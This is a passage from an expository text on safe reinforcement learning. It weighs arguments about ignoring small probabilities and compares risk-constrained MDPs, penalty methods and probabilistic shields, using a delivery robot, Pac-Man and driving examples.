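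A fixed horizon isn't always necessary, though, if the agent eventually stops taking the risk. Spork and colleagues describe a bound from control theory that replaces the horizon with the expected number of steps until the process reaches either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. The bound requires that the target be reachable from both of the compared states or from neither, and deleting a transition can change that.

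The argument with two robots gives a similar bound without this condition. The chance of ever making a dropped transition is at most η times the expected number of steps at which one could occur. Suppose the robot has a 1 per cent chance of switching to the detour for good after each careful ledge trip it survives. It then makes about 95 ledge trips on average, so its risk over an endless run is at most 9.5 per cent, and the true risk is 4.8 per cent.

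## Arguments for and against neglecting small probabilities

With a probability threshold of 0.005, the delivery robot may take the ledge any number of times, and it eventually breaks. A designer might still think that ignoring very unlikely outcomes is reasonable and that this threshold was too high. Philosophers have argued for three centuries about whether to ignore small probabilities. Writers on risk regulation call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. Decision theorists use "discounting small probabilities" to mean treating them as zero.

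Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested neglecting cases with very small probabilities in a letter of 1714, in response to a puzzle about a game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^n if that takes n flips. Each possible n adds (1/2^n) × 2^n = $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, although half of all games pay only $2. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should neglect small probabilities however much is at stake. Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) treats doing so as permissible but not required, according to *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), a thesis that compares the different versions of the idea.

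### Why some outcomes might have to be left out

The case for neglect starts from the claim that almost every action could conceivably end in disaster. Francis's *Summary* of a paper on tiny probabilities gives the example of walking to the shops. A car might kill the shopper, but staying at home and running out of toilet paper would be too timid. Staying at home also carries some risk, since houses sometimes burn down.

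Actions can have unlikely outcomes in the world that a model omits. The robot's "detour" has a single outcome only because the table leaves out meteorites and falling trees. Every finite model leaves out most of what could happen, so designers neglect small probabilities whether or not they use a threshold. With a threshold, they at least apply the same standard to every outcome they have thought of.

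The next premise is that a rule that forbids every action gives no guidance. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes this problem for moral absolutism, the view that no benefit can justify breaking certain duties, such as the duty not to kill. If breaking the duty is infinitely bad, any act with the slightest chance of breaking it has an expected value of minus infinity, the same as an act that is certain to break it. The worst-case rule likewise gives no guidance when the safe set is empty.

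Defenders of neglect conclude that one must ignore some outcomes. This is the weakest step in their argument, because there are other ways to distinguish between actions, such as always choosing the one with the least risk. But an absolutist who followed that rule would have to stay "huddled in the corner" (Shelly Kagan's phrase, which Barrington quotes) for fear of killing someone by accident. A robot that followed it would accept a detour of any length to lower its risk by one in a billion.

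One could also weight the value of each outcome by its probability, as standard decision theory does. If outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad, large enough stakes outweigh any improbability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

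Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only two ways to avoid gambles like this. One is to refuse, at some point, an arbitrarily large gain for the sake of a tiny reduction in risk. The other is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Neglecting small probabilities does the first, which counts against it, but every alternative also has a drawback.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish accepting a risk after weighing it up from ignoring it, which means leaving it out of the weighing. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because the medicine is worth it, but that doesn't make the risk negligible. This distinction limits the case for neglect. The robot must be allowed to act despite some risk, but a rule that accepted small risks could allow this without deleting anything from the model.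 Neglect can still save work, as when CIRCA's planner no longer had to list everything a tornado could do to an aircraft.

### One crash or ten

Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.04. A rule that ignores outcomes with probability below ε = 0.005 labels the action unsafe. An engineer then makes the model more detailed by replacing "crash" with ten kinds of crash, one for each part of the robot that might hit the wall, each with probability 0.004. The rule now ignores all ten and labels the action safe, although the robot is as likely to crash as before.

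Any risk, however large, can be ignored in this way if its outcomes are described in enough detail. Pruss (2022) gives the example of a lottery that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 to some large N. The lottery is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, every prize has a probability below the threshold and there is nothing left to evaluate. Beckstead and Thomas add that with a continuous quantity, every exact outcome can have probability zero.

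Kosonen considers solving this by counting two outcomes as the same unless the agent prefers one to the other. Ten equally bad crashes would then be a single outcome again. But bad outcomes often differ slightly. Barrington describes two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile with a 0.004 chance of going astray and hitting a building. Boris's missile would kill 100 civilians. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, killing either 99 or 101 civilians, each with probability 0.002. Under a threshold of 0.003, Boris must not fire but Doris may. The fault isn't in the descriptions, since both commanders have described their situations correctly.

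A better solution is for the designer to fix in advance the total probability η that may be discarded, instead of the threshold ε. Pruss objects that this leaves open which possibilities to discard first, and the order does matter. Starting with the least likely outcomes, as the designer did in the previous section, keeps the risk within the limit, but the labels still depend on how the outcomes are described. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and the action with the 0.04 chance of a crash can also bring the robot home early or late, with probability 0.02 each. The designer deletes the early and late arrivals first, which leaves only 0.01 of the limit, so the crash can't be deleted and the action is unsafe. If the engineer splits the crash into ten outcomes, each less likely than an early or late arrival, the designer deletes those first and the action is safe.

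Discarding the worst outcomes first solves the problem. If c(s′) measures how bad the next state is, the label of an action becomes:

L(s, a) = the smallest x for which P(c(s′) > x | s, a) ≤ η

This number, the (1 − η)-quantile of c, is the worst that can happen if we ignore the worst outcomes up to a total probability of η. Splitting an outcome into equally bad pieces doesn't change the probability of anything worse than x, so it can't change the label. With η = 0, the formula reduces to the worst-case rule. For η = 0.003 and badness measured in deaths, the label is 100 for Boris and 99 for Doris, so it is hard to see how one could be allowed to fire but not the other.

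With only two labels, an action is unsafe if the total probability of its unsafe next states is above η. Elimination works as before, except that it removes a state when every action there has a probability above η of leaving the set. For the delivery robot, η = 0.005 gives the same labels as the threshold did.

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a two-sided version called tail discounting, which ignores both the best and the worst outcomes except to break ties. They don't endorse it, but they find it more defensible than a threshold on single outcomes.

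The quantile rule detects a risk that is split across several outcomes of one action, but it can miss a risk that is split across several time steps. When η = 0.005, the rule labels a crossing with a crash probability of 0.008 unsafe if the crossing is modelled as a single action. If the model divides the crossing into two steps, each with a crash probability of about 0.004, the rule labels both steps safe, even though the total crash probability is still about 0.008.

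### A scratch and a catastrophe

Suppose two actions each cause an accident with probability 0.004. One accident would scratch the robot and the other would blow up the depot. With η = 0.005, the quantile rule ignores both accidents and gives the two actions the same label, as the original threshold would. Barrington objects that every rule that ignores improbable states leaves the agent indifferent between a risk of something bad and an equal risk of something much worse.

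*Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) gives an example in which ignoring the outcomes beyond a quantile changes which of two options is chosen. The options have 0.8-quantiles of 0.106 and 0.122, so someone who wants the higher quantile picks the second. Someone who also considers the average of the outcomes beyond the quantile picks the first. The example concerns good outcomes, but the same can happen with bad ones.

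Kosonen gives a more alarming example. One gamble pays $1 with probability 0.98 and otherwise nothing. The other pays $1 with probability 0.99 and loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.01. Under one version of discounting with a threshold of 0.02, the agent ignores the possible loss, values the gambles at $0.98 and $0.99, and takes the second, as it would even if the possible loss were a trillion dollars.

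The natural reply is to lower the threshold for worse outcomes. Lundgren and Stefánsson attribute a definition of this kind to Joseph Fiksel, who counts a risk as *de minimis* if its expected harm (probability times severity) is small enough. If the limit is 0.005 and a scratch has severity 1, one may ignore a scratch with a probability below 0.005, but an explosion of severity 1,000 only if its probability is below five in a million.

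But this reply brings back the problem that neglect was meant to solve. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a wallet and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the victim finds this too improbable, the stranger promises more. A mugger who makes threats instead could get past Fiksel's limit by naming a severe enough harm. This is why Monton ignores small probabilities "regardless of the utilities". An upper limit on severity would stop the mugger, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is one, since additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

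A designer of a safe agent has a simpler solution. The model has finitely many states, so some error state is the worst, and nobody can add a worse one while the agent is running. The designer can sort the error states into a few classes and give each class its own η, such as 0.01 for scratches and one in a million for injuries. Differences within a class still don't count, and someone has to choose the boundaries between classes.

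A related fault, which is harder to remove, is that the labels treat a trap state like an error state even if the agent would probably escape. So with η = 0.005, the riskier of the two shortcuts in the previous section is still the one labelled safe. Measuring severity by the risk in the next state would correct this, but the designer would then have to calculate risks, which the labels were meant to avoid.

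### Removing a risk for free

Lundgren and Stefánsson also imagine a risk analyst who has to rank two playground paints by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability that such a child will use the playground is below the threshold, the analyst has to rank the paints as equally good. But the harmless paint is better if such a child comes and just as good otherwise. The ranking therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better than another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. The threshold also gives the analyst no reason to take even a free precaution against a neglected risk.

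A defender of thresholds for labelling can reply that a label only marks an action as permitted, and that the agent can still choose the less risky of two permitted actions. This reply works if the agent ranks the permitted actions with the original model. An agent that plans with the trimmed model can't compare risks that the model leaves out. If the trimmed model contains no skids, for instance, better brakes appear to have no value, and the robot would turn them down if they made it any slower.

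Monton suggests using dominance reasoning alongside the threshold, and one way to do this is to let the neglected outcomes break ties. Kosonen shows that a tie-breaker isn't enough. Here are the payoffs of two options in four possible states:

| Probability of the state | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and is better in the second state. With a threshold of 0.03, the rule deletes the $100 prize from both options and rescales the remaining probabilities. A is then worth 0.5/0.99 × $10 = $5.05, and B is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10 = $5.00. These values are not tied, so a tie-breaker would not apply and the agent chooses A. B comes out worse because raising its prize from $10 to $100 in the second state moves that state's probability to a prize the rule deletes.

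Tail discounting avoids this mistake because it discards the same total probability from every option. Both options are then worth about $5.11, and the tie-breaker favours B. So limiting the total probability discarded helps here, as it does with splitting. But ties are rare in practice. If A paid one cent more in the first state, the agent would prefer A and again ignore B's better chance of $100.

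Kosonen's remaining objection, which applies even to tail discounting, concerns sequences of choices. Suppose the gamble with a 0.99 chance of $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000,000 unfolds in two stages. With probability 0.98, the agent receives $1 at once. Otherwise, it can either withdraw and receive nothing or accept an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000. It would withdraw, because a one-half probability of losing $1,000,000 is far above any sensible threshold for ignoring an outcome.

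Before the first stage, the agent can foresee that if it keeps the right to withdraw, it will end up with a 0.98 chance of $1 and otherwise nothing. It values this less than the full gamble, so it will pay a small fee to give up the right, which also removes its protection against a million-dollar loss. It then holds the full gamble minus the fee, although it could have had the full gamble for free by not withdrawing.

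The agent could avoid the fee by deciding in advance never to withdraw and keeping to that plan. Kosonen rejects this because the agent would then face an even chance of losing a million dollars when it could walk away. The delivery robot could make a similar mistake. At the depot, where a skid is improbable enough to ignore, it would trade a rope that could save it after a skid for even the smallest gain in speed. If it then reached Skid, it would have an even chance of needing the rope.

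These objections have led one defender of neglect to stop using probability as the measure. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) proposes ignoring states that are too abnormal rather than too improbable. This may help with splitting, because describing one crash as ten kinds of crash makes each kind less probable but no more abnormal. It doesn't help with dominance, because the two paints still count as equally good if a child with the rare condition visiting the playground would be abnormal enough to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against Smith's theory and attribute its problems to its reliance on the *de minimis* principle.

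### Which cutoff, and for what

Any cutoff separates risks that are almost equal. Lundgren and Stefánsson quote Martin Peterson, who asks why one should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not a risk that is a thousandth of a per cent higher. Peterson himself thinks that some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't, but that the boundary between them is vague. That is a fair description of how people judge risks, but a shield requires an exact cutoff.

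Some authors have looked for a cutoff that isn't arbitrary. One proposal is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as that from radioactive radon gas, are serious. Another proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could ever establish that the harm had occurred. Sven Ove Hansson gives a counterexample with three substances, each of which raises the chance of death by half a percentage point. If the chance was close to zero before, doctors can identify the victims. If it was 1 per cent, they can tell only that about a third of the deaths are due to the substance. If it was 10 per cent, the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation, even though the substance does as much harm as in the other two cases.

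*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) derives a cutoff for ignoring small probabilities from a more general principle. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. The cutoff applies to sets of outcomes, so dividing an outcome into several less likely ones doesn't affect it. But it varies with the amounts at stake and with how uncertain the agent's prospects already are, so there is no single number below which one may always ignore a probability.

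Kosonen reports three numbers that people have proposed:

| Author | Cutoff | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | the difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | the chance of about fifty tails in a row |

The highest cutoff is about 200 billion times the lowest. Monton accepts such differences and thinks each person may choose their own cutoff, within reason. This view is easier to accept when people risk only their own lives than when a designer chooses a robot's cutoff for everyone who might meet it.

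Arbitrariness alone is a weak objection to a probability threshold for ignoring outcomes, because risk limits are arbitrary too. An engineer who allows a risk of 0.001 can't explain why 0.0011 would be too much. But the engineer's number is the probability of an accident over a whole run, so people can compare it with other dangers they accept. They can't do that with a threshold for a single transition unless they know how many transitions there will be.

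Small risks add up when they are repeated. Reasonable people may ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, which is Buffon's threshold for a negligible probability. At the same daily rate, the chance of dying within a year is about 1 in 28, and someone with a family would be unwise to ignore that.

The unit can also be too small because it covers only one person. Kosonen describes someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person in the crowd enjoys the excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so the shot seems to be in everyone's interest. But it will probably hit someone. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* concludes that what is best for each individual may not be best for the population. On this view, one can keep the threshold only by not applying it person by person.

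Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the choice of unit creates a dilemma. If regulators apply the threshold locally, each community may ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone somewhere. If they apply it globally, they have to add up a new chemical's effects on everyone, now and in the future, together with those of other chemicals still to come. Nobody can do that, and a rule that requires it saves no work. Aven and Seif have defended the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) discusses their defence. The principle may well be useful where someone has already checked that the ignored risks are small in total, but the threshold doesn't provide that check.

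Kosonen reports that Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem in 2016 about choices that one agent makes over time, and that Nicholas Smith and Monton both replied that the agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. By this standard, the robot should evaluate all its ledge trips together, and since 1,386 trips are more likely than not to break it, the risk is no longer negligible. But it is unclear which choices are similar enough. If trips along a second ledge counted separately, the robot could double its risk by alternating between the two.

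The obvious way to avoid such questions is to count the total risk from everything the agent does under one policy. A designer can do this more easily than a regulator, because the dangers are listed in the model and the designer usually has some idea of how long the agent will run. The designer can therefore calculate the total, or at least bound it. Even a single robot's whole life may be too small a unit if many robots use the same policy. If 10,000 robots each have a 0.001 risk of breaking, about ten will break, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000.

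A designer could divide a risk limit for the whole fleet by the number of robots and steps to get an η for each action. For a fleet risk of 0.001 over a year, with one action per second, η would be about 1 in 300 trillion, which is only about seven times Monton's cutoff. The rule would then discard almost no outcomes that a designer had thought worth modelling. To allow larger risks for a few actions, the designer would have to add up the risk of the whole policy, and could then judge that total without deleting any outcomes.

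## Replacing labels with limits on risk

A designer can also add up the risk of a whole policy without deleting outcomes or labelling actions. The agent then looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those whose risk stays within the limit ν. This is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one total while keeping another within a bound.

### Risk as a second return

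Geibel and Wysotzki show that an agent can estimate risk with the methods it already uses to estimate reward. They attach a cost to every transition. It is 1 when the agent leaves an error state for an extra final state, and 0 otherwise. A run can incur this cost only once, so its total cost is 1 if it reaches an error state and 0 if it doesn't. The expected total cost is therefore the risk:

ρ^π(s) = E[c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + … | s_0 = s]

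The sum doesn't discount later costs, so an error after a thousand steps counts as much as an error after one. If V^π is the expected total reward of a policy π, the agent's problem is:

maximise V^π, subject to ρ^π(s) ≤ ν for every starting state s that matters

Under a risk limit, the best plan can include a random choice. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for each careful ledge trip it starts and nothing for detours, and the risk limit is 0.001. The robot has a 0.0005 probability of breaking on each ledge trip, so its total risk is 0.0005 times the expected number of trips it starts. The limit therefore allows two trips on average. A robot that plans exactly two trips averages slightly fewer, because it may break on the first. It can use the remaining risk by making a third trip with a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

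A stranger policy does equally well. The robot makes one random draw at the start. With probability 0.001 it takes the ledge repeatedly until it breaks, and otherwise it never takes the ledge. Its risk of breaking is 0.001, and it again averages two trips. The limit applies to the risk before the draw, so it allows a policy that sometimes makes the robot certain to break.

Geibel and Wysotzki note that the best policies for such problems generally need memory and random choices. They still search only among memoryless policies without randomness, partly to keep the agent's behaviour predictable. The robot's risk from Depot would then be either 0 or 1, unless its state also counted its trips. In their main experiment, the state includes the time step, which lets the policy change during a run.

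### The weighted sum and the feed tank

To find a good policy within the limit, Geibel and Wysotzki combine the two totals into one:

V_ξ = ξV − ρ

The weight ξ determines how much reward matters compared with risk. The agent starts with ξ = 0, so it learns to minimise risk. If the risk of the resulting policy exceeds the limit, the agent has found no acceptable policy. Otherwise it raises ξ in small steps, learning again after each one, until the risk exceeds the limit.

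In the grid described earlier, the search stopped at ξ = 0.64, with the risk from every non-error square within the limit. The policy with the least risk had an average value of 0.442, only slightly below the 0.46 of the policy with the highest reward.

The main experiment concerns a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best when the flow from the tank stays at 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps. During these steps, the inflow varies randomly around an average that falls from 1.8 to 0.2 and then rises to 1.2. At each step, the level changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. The agent chooses an outflow between 0.55 and 1.05 and receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the outflow and 0.8.

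A constant outflow of 0.8 would give a perfect reward. But with average inflow, the level would peak at 0.74, so slightly more inflow would push it over the upper bound. The agent has to give up some reward to leave more room below the bound.

Geibel and Wysotzki compared their method with an analytical one that Li and colleagues had published in 2002. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better:

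| Controller | What it responds to | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical (Li and colleagues) | time only | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned schedule | time only | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned controller | time and tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller did best, but unlike the analytical one, it could observe the level. When both followed a fixed schedule, the learned controller did better at one risk limit and worse at the other. The experiment does establish that a learner can trade reward against risk without knowing the distribution of the inflow.

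Geibel and Wysotzki tested each policy on only 1,000 simulated runs. That is enough to check a limit of 0.1 but not one of 0.001, because a policy that just met the lower limit would fail about once. When the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within bounds, the lowest risk the method reached was 0.062, so a designer with a limit of 0.05 would have had no acceptable policy.

The tank also shows why they define risk separately from reward. Neuneier and Mihatsch's learning method has a setting for how strongly the agent should avoid bad returns, but this setting made no difference on the tank. Always choosing 0.8 gives the best possible return every time, so a method based only on returns can't detect the risk that the tank will overflow.

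### Risk limits, cost limits and penalties

When error states end the run, a limit on risk is the same as a limit on expected cost. The two limits differ when a run can include several errors. Suppose a robot must choose one of three routes to a customer, and collisions don't end the trip. One route is a tunnel, where a robot that gets stuck hits the wall ten times before someone frees it.

| Route | Time | Probability of any collision | Expected number of collisions |
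|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel | 12 minutes | 0.0008 | 0.008 |
| Alley | 10 minutes | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Three designers could send the robot along three different routes:

- With a limit of 0.001 on the probability of a collision, the robot takes the tunnel.
- With a limit of 0.001 on the expected number of collisions, it takes the main road.
- With a penalty of 1,000 minutes per collision and no limit, it takes the alley, which costs 10 + 4 = 14 minutes. The other two routes cost 20 minutes each.

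The cost limit makes sense if every collision does further damage, and the risk limit makes sense if only the first one matters. When each collision counts as 1, the expected number of collisions is at least the probability of having any, so a policy that meets the cost limit also meets a risk limit of the same value. This guarantee no longer holds if a minor collision counts as less than 1.

No penalty per collision would lead the robot to choose the tunnel, because the alley is faster and has fewer expected collisions. A penalty for only the first collision would lead it to choose the tunnel if the penalty were between 625 and 10,000 minutes, but that range depends on the travel times. If the main road took 12.4 minutes, the robot would take the alley for penalties below 600 minutes and the main road for penalties above that. No penalty would then lead it to choose the tunnel, even though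 the tunnel would still be the fastest route within the risk limit.

The weighted sum has the same limitation. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that if reward and risk have the same discount factor, maximising the sum is equivalent to adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. Raising ξ therefore amounts to lowering the penalty while monitoring the risk. If the main road takes 12.4 minutes, their search would switch directly from the main road to the alley, reject the alley as too risky, and return to the main road. Their method therefore stays within the risk limit but can miss the best acceptable policy.

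Is there a penalty that is always large enough? Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive one for tasks in which every run eventually ends. In their simplest example, each step costs 1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state also costs only 1, the best policy is to go straight there and end the run. The agent goes to the goal only if the penalty is above 2. In general, they set the reward for an unsafe state just below:

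min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest time a run can be expected to last. C measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. The example has R_min = −1, R_max = 0, D = 2 and C = 1, so the formula gives −2. In a more random world, where C is 0.1, the penalty would have to be ten times as large for the same D.

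With a penalty this large, the agent minimises the probability of an error, whatever the other rewards are. The designer therefore can't specify that a risk of 0.001 is acceptable, and the robot with three routes would always take the main road. Very large penalties also slow learning. Calculating C and D exactly would require comparing all policies, so in practice the agent estimates the penalty from the rewards and values it has seen so far.

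Nangue Tasse and colleagues also criticise cost limits because designers usually set them so high that violations remain unacceptably frequent. Discounting makes this worse by understating long-run risk. If the delivery robot takes the ledge forever, it is certain to break, but if each step's cost counts 1 per cent less than the one before, its discounted risk is only 0.024. That figure would be correct if the robot had a 1 per cent chance of retiring after each step, but it is about forty times too low for a robot that keeps working.

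Some recent methods enforce a cost limit during the run. *ProSh* (2025) gives the agent a budget of expected cost and combines this budget with a shield that adjusts the agent's action probabilities before the agent draws an action. The method's guarantee depends on how accurately the agent has learned to predict costs.

### The δ-shield

A limit on a policy's risk doesn't determine whether an agent may take a particular action now. It also doesn't protect the agent during training. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner estimates risk from the errors it makes, which is acceptable in a simulated tank but not in a real one. Shields for probabilistic safety therefore evaluate individual actions again, but by the size of each action's risk.

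Let r(s, a) be the risk of taking action a in state s if the agent makes the safest choices from then on. It satisfies:

r(s, a) = sum of P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′), over all next states s′

r(s) = 1 if s is an error state, and otherwise min r(s, a), over all actions a available in s

These equations replace the maximum over the support in the worst-case rule with a weighted average. As before, they can have several solutions. To find the right one, the designer starts with r = 0 for every state that is not an error state and applies the equations repeatedly.

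Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with the lowest one available. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their δ-shield allows action a in state s if:

δ × r(s, a) ≤ min r(s, a′), over all actions a′ available in s

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action with up to twice the lowest risk. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any action. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

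This flexibility doesn't help the delivery robot. "Detour" has a risk of 0, so the shield allows "ledge" only if δ × 0.0005 is at most 0, which rules it out for any δ above zero. Likewise, every state in the safe set has an action with zero risk, so the shield allows only zero-risk actions there. The worst-case rule labels exactly these actions safe, so the two rules can differ only outside the safe set.

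A δ-shield limits the ratio between an action's risk and the risk of the safest action, so it is strict when there is little danger and lenient when there is a lot. Suppose δ is 0.5. If the safest action has a risk of 0.00001, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.00003, although the difference is only 0.00002. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, the shield allows one with a risk of 0.8, a difference of 0.4. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which limits the difference instead of the ratio.

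A tiny change to the model can greatly change which actions the δ-shield allows. If the detour had a one-in-a-billion chance of a skid, the robot would eventually break under every policy, so every action would have a risk of 1. The shield would then allow all of them, including "hurry", even with δ = 1.

Jansen and colleagues avoid this by counting only errors within the next few steps, ten in their experiments. Over ten steps, the risk is about 4.5 in a billion for the slippery detour and about 0.0005 for a trip that starts with "ledge". The shield can distinguish between the two again, and blocks "ledge" unless δ is below about 0.00001. But it can't detect a danger that takes more than ten steps to cause an error.

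#### Pac-Man and the warehouse

In the first experiment, Pac-Man had to collect all the dots in a maze without being caught by a ghost. It gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. The researchers observed how the ghosts moved in small mazes and built a model from these observations. They left out the dots, which don't affect safety, and this reduced the model of a classic maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12. They then calculated the risks in separate pieces of about a million states each.

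The results are averages over 300 training episodes:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Mazes cleared without shield | Mazes cleared with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours to compute. With it, Pac-Man never cleared the maze. Its average score was 340 despite losing 500 points for being caught, so it must have collected more than 84 dots per episode on average.

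Jansen and colleagues attribute the failures with three and four ghosts to the short horizon, since ten steps are too few to foresee being surrounded. Another likely cause is that they calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results. The best escape from one ghost can lead straight to another, so the combined estimate may be too low when several ghosts close in.

In the second experiment, a forklift truck had to deliver packages in a warehouse shared with other trucks. Most of the danger was near the exit, where all the trucks had to go. Without a shield, the truck finished 16 per cent of its runs and scored −186 on average. A shield that covered only the two crossings nearest the exit raised these figures to 31 per cent and −28. Covering eight crossings raised them to 71 per cent and 420, and covering more made little further difference.

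These improvements are large, but the starting point was weak. It was a simple learner from a university course that used a few hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. The shield also lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress, so the results don't show how well any fixed δ would work.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues later computed the risks while the agent was on its way to its next decision, so they no longer had to cover every state in advance. In their tests on a two-player version of the game Snake, shielded agents did better during training. But once the shield was removed, their policies were in most cases less safe than those of agents trained without one. Penalising the agent for choosing blocked actions didn't solve this, so the shield had to stay in place after training.

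### A fixed limit for each action

A shield can also use an absolute rule, which allows an action if its risk r(s, a) is at most a fixed number λ, however safe the other actions are. In some states no action meets this limit, and the shield then usually falls back to allowing only the safest action.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, used this rule for a simulated car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. The car could take an action only if it could still complete the turn without a collision with a probability above 0.9999. Otherwise it took the safest action. Here are the results of 10,000 simulations with another car and a pedestrian at the junction:

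| Policy | Collisions | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Learning with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice among the allowed actions | 0 | 87 |
| Learning with the shield | 0 | 28 |

The researchers tried collision penalties from 1 to 5, with a reward of 1 for completing the turn. The table shows the best compromise, a penalty of 1.5. With a penalty of 5, the car stayed where it was. The shielded car reached some combinations of speed and safety that none of the penalties they tried produced.

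Even the random policy had no collisions, so the safety came from the shield and not from what the car had learned. But 10,000 runs are too few to confirm that the car meets the requirement. A car with a collision rate of 0.0003, three times the permitted rate, would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a collision. The researchers also computed separate lists of allowed actions for the other car and the pedestrian, then allowed only the actions on both lists. As with the ghosts, an action can be on both lists even if no later manoeuvre avoids both road users.

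A fixed limit is stricter than a relative one in dangerous states. Cano Córdoba compares the two using a threshold of 0.6 and a state where the best action avoids harm with probability 0.75. The fixed limit allows only actions that avoid harm with a probability of at least 0.6. The relative limit, as he states it, lowers that minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. He multiplies the best action's probability of avoiding harm by the threshold, whereas Jansen and colleagues divide the lowest risk by it. With δ = 0.6, their formula would allow a risk of up to 0.25/0.6 = 0.417, which means a probability of avoiding harm of at least 0.583.

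This difference matters most when a perfectly safe action is available. The delivery robot avoids breaking with probability 0.9995 if it takes one ledge trip and then only detours. Cano Córdoba's relative rule therefore allows "ledge" for any threshold up to 0.9995, while Jansen and colleagues' rule blocks it for any δ above zero. To interpret a claim that a system has a "relative" shield, a reader needs to know which probability the shield compares.

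For the delivery robot, a fixed limit of 0.001 gives the labels found earlier, which allow "ledge" but not "hurry". At Skid, no action meets the limit, so the fallback lets the robot brake. If the robot survives, it returns to Depot, where "ledge" still has a risk of 0.0005 and the shield allows it again. A robot that keeps choosing "ledge" eventually breaks with probability 1, even though the shield checks every step.

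The risk of 0.0005 is correct if the robot takes the safest actions after its trip, but the shield doesn't require this. At each visit to Depot, the shield repeats the calculation as if the robot had taken no risks before and would take none later. Bouton and colleagues state that their limit on actions carries over to the trained policy, but this example shows that it doesn't always. The problem is smaller for a car that turns left once than for one that drives all day.

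Jansen and colleagues recognise that a series of bad choices can lead to an error with high probability, even if each choice looks acceptable. They suggest a stricter test, which assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous choices from then on. An action that passes has a risk within the limit whatever the agent does next. But after any action, the robot could take the ledge forever, so every action, including "detour", has a risk of 1 under this test, and the shield would block them all.

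Changing the fixed limit doesn't help either. If the limit is below 0.0005, the shield never allows the ledge, and if it is 0.0005 or higher, the shield allows any number of trips. No limit allows one trip and forbids the thousandth, because the robot is in the same state before both. Newer shields still have this weakness. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities from experience, but it also ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. To limit the risk of the whole run, a shield would have to keep track of the risk the robot had already taken.

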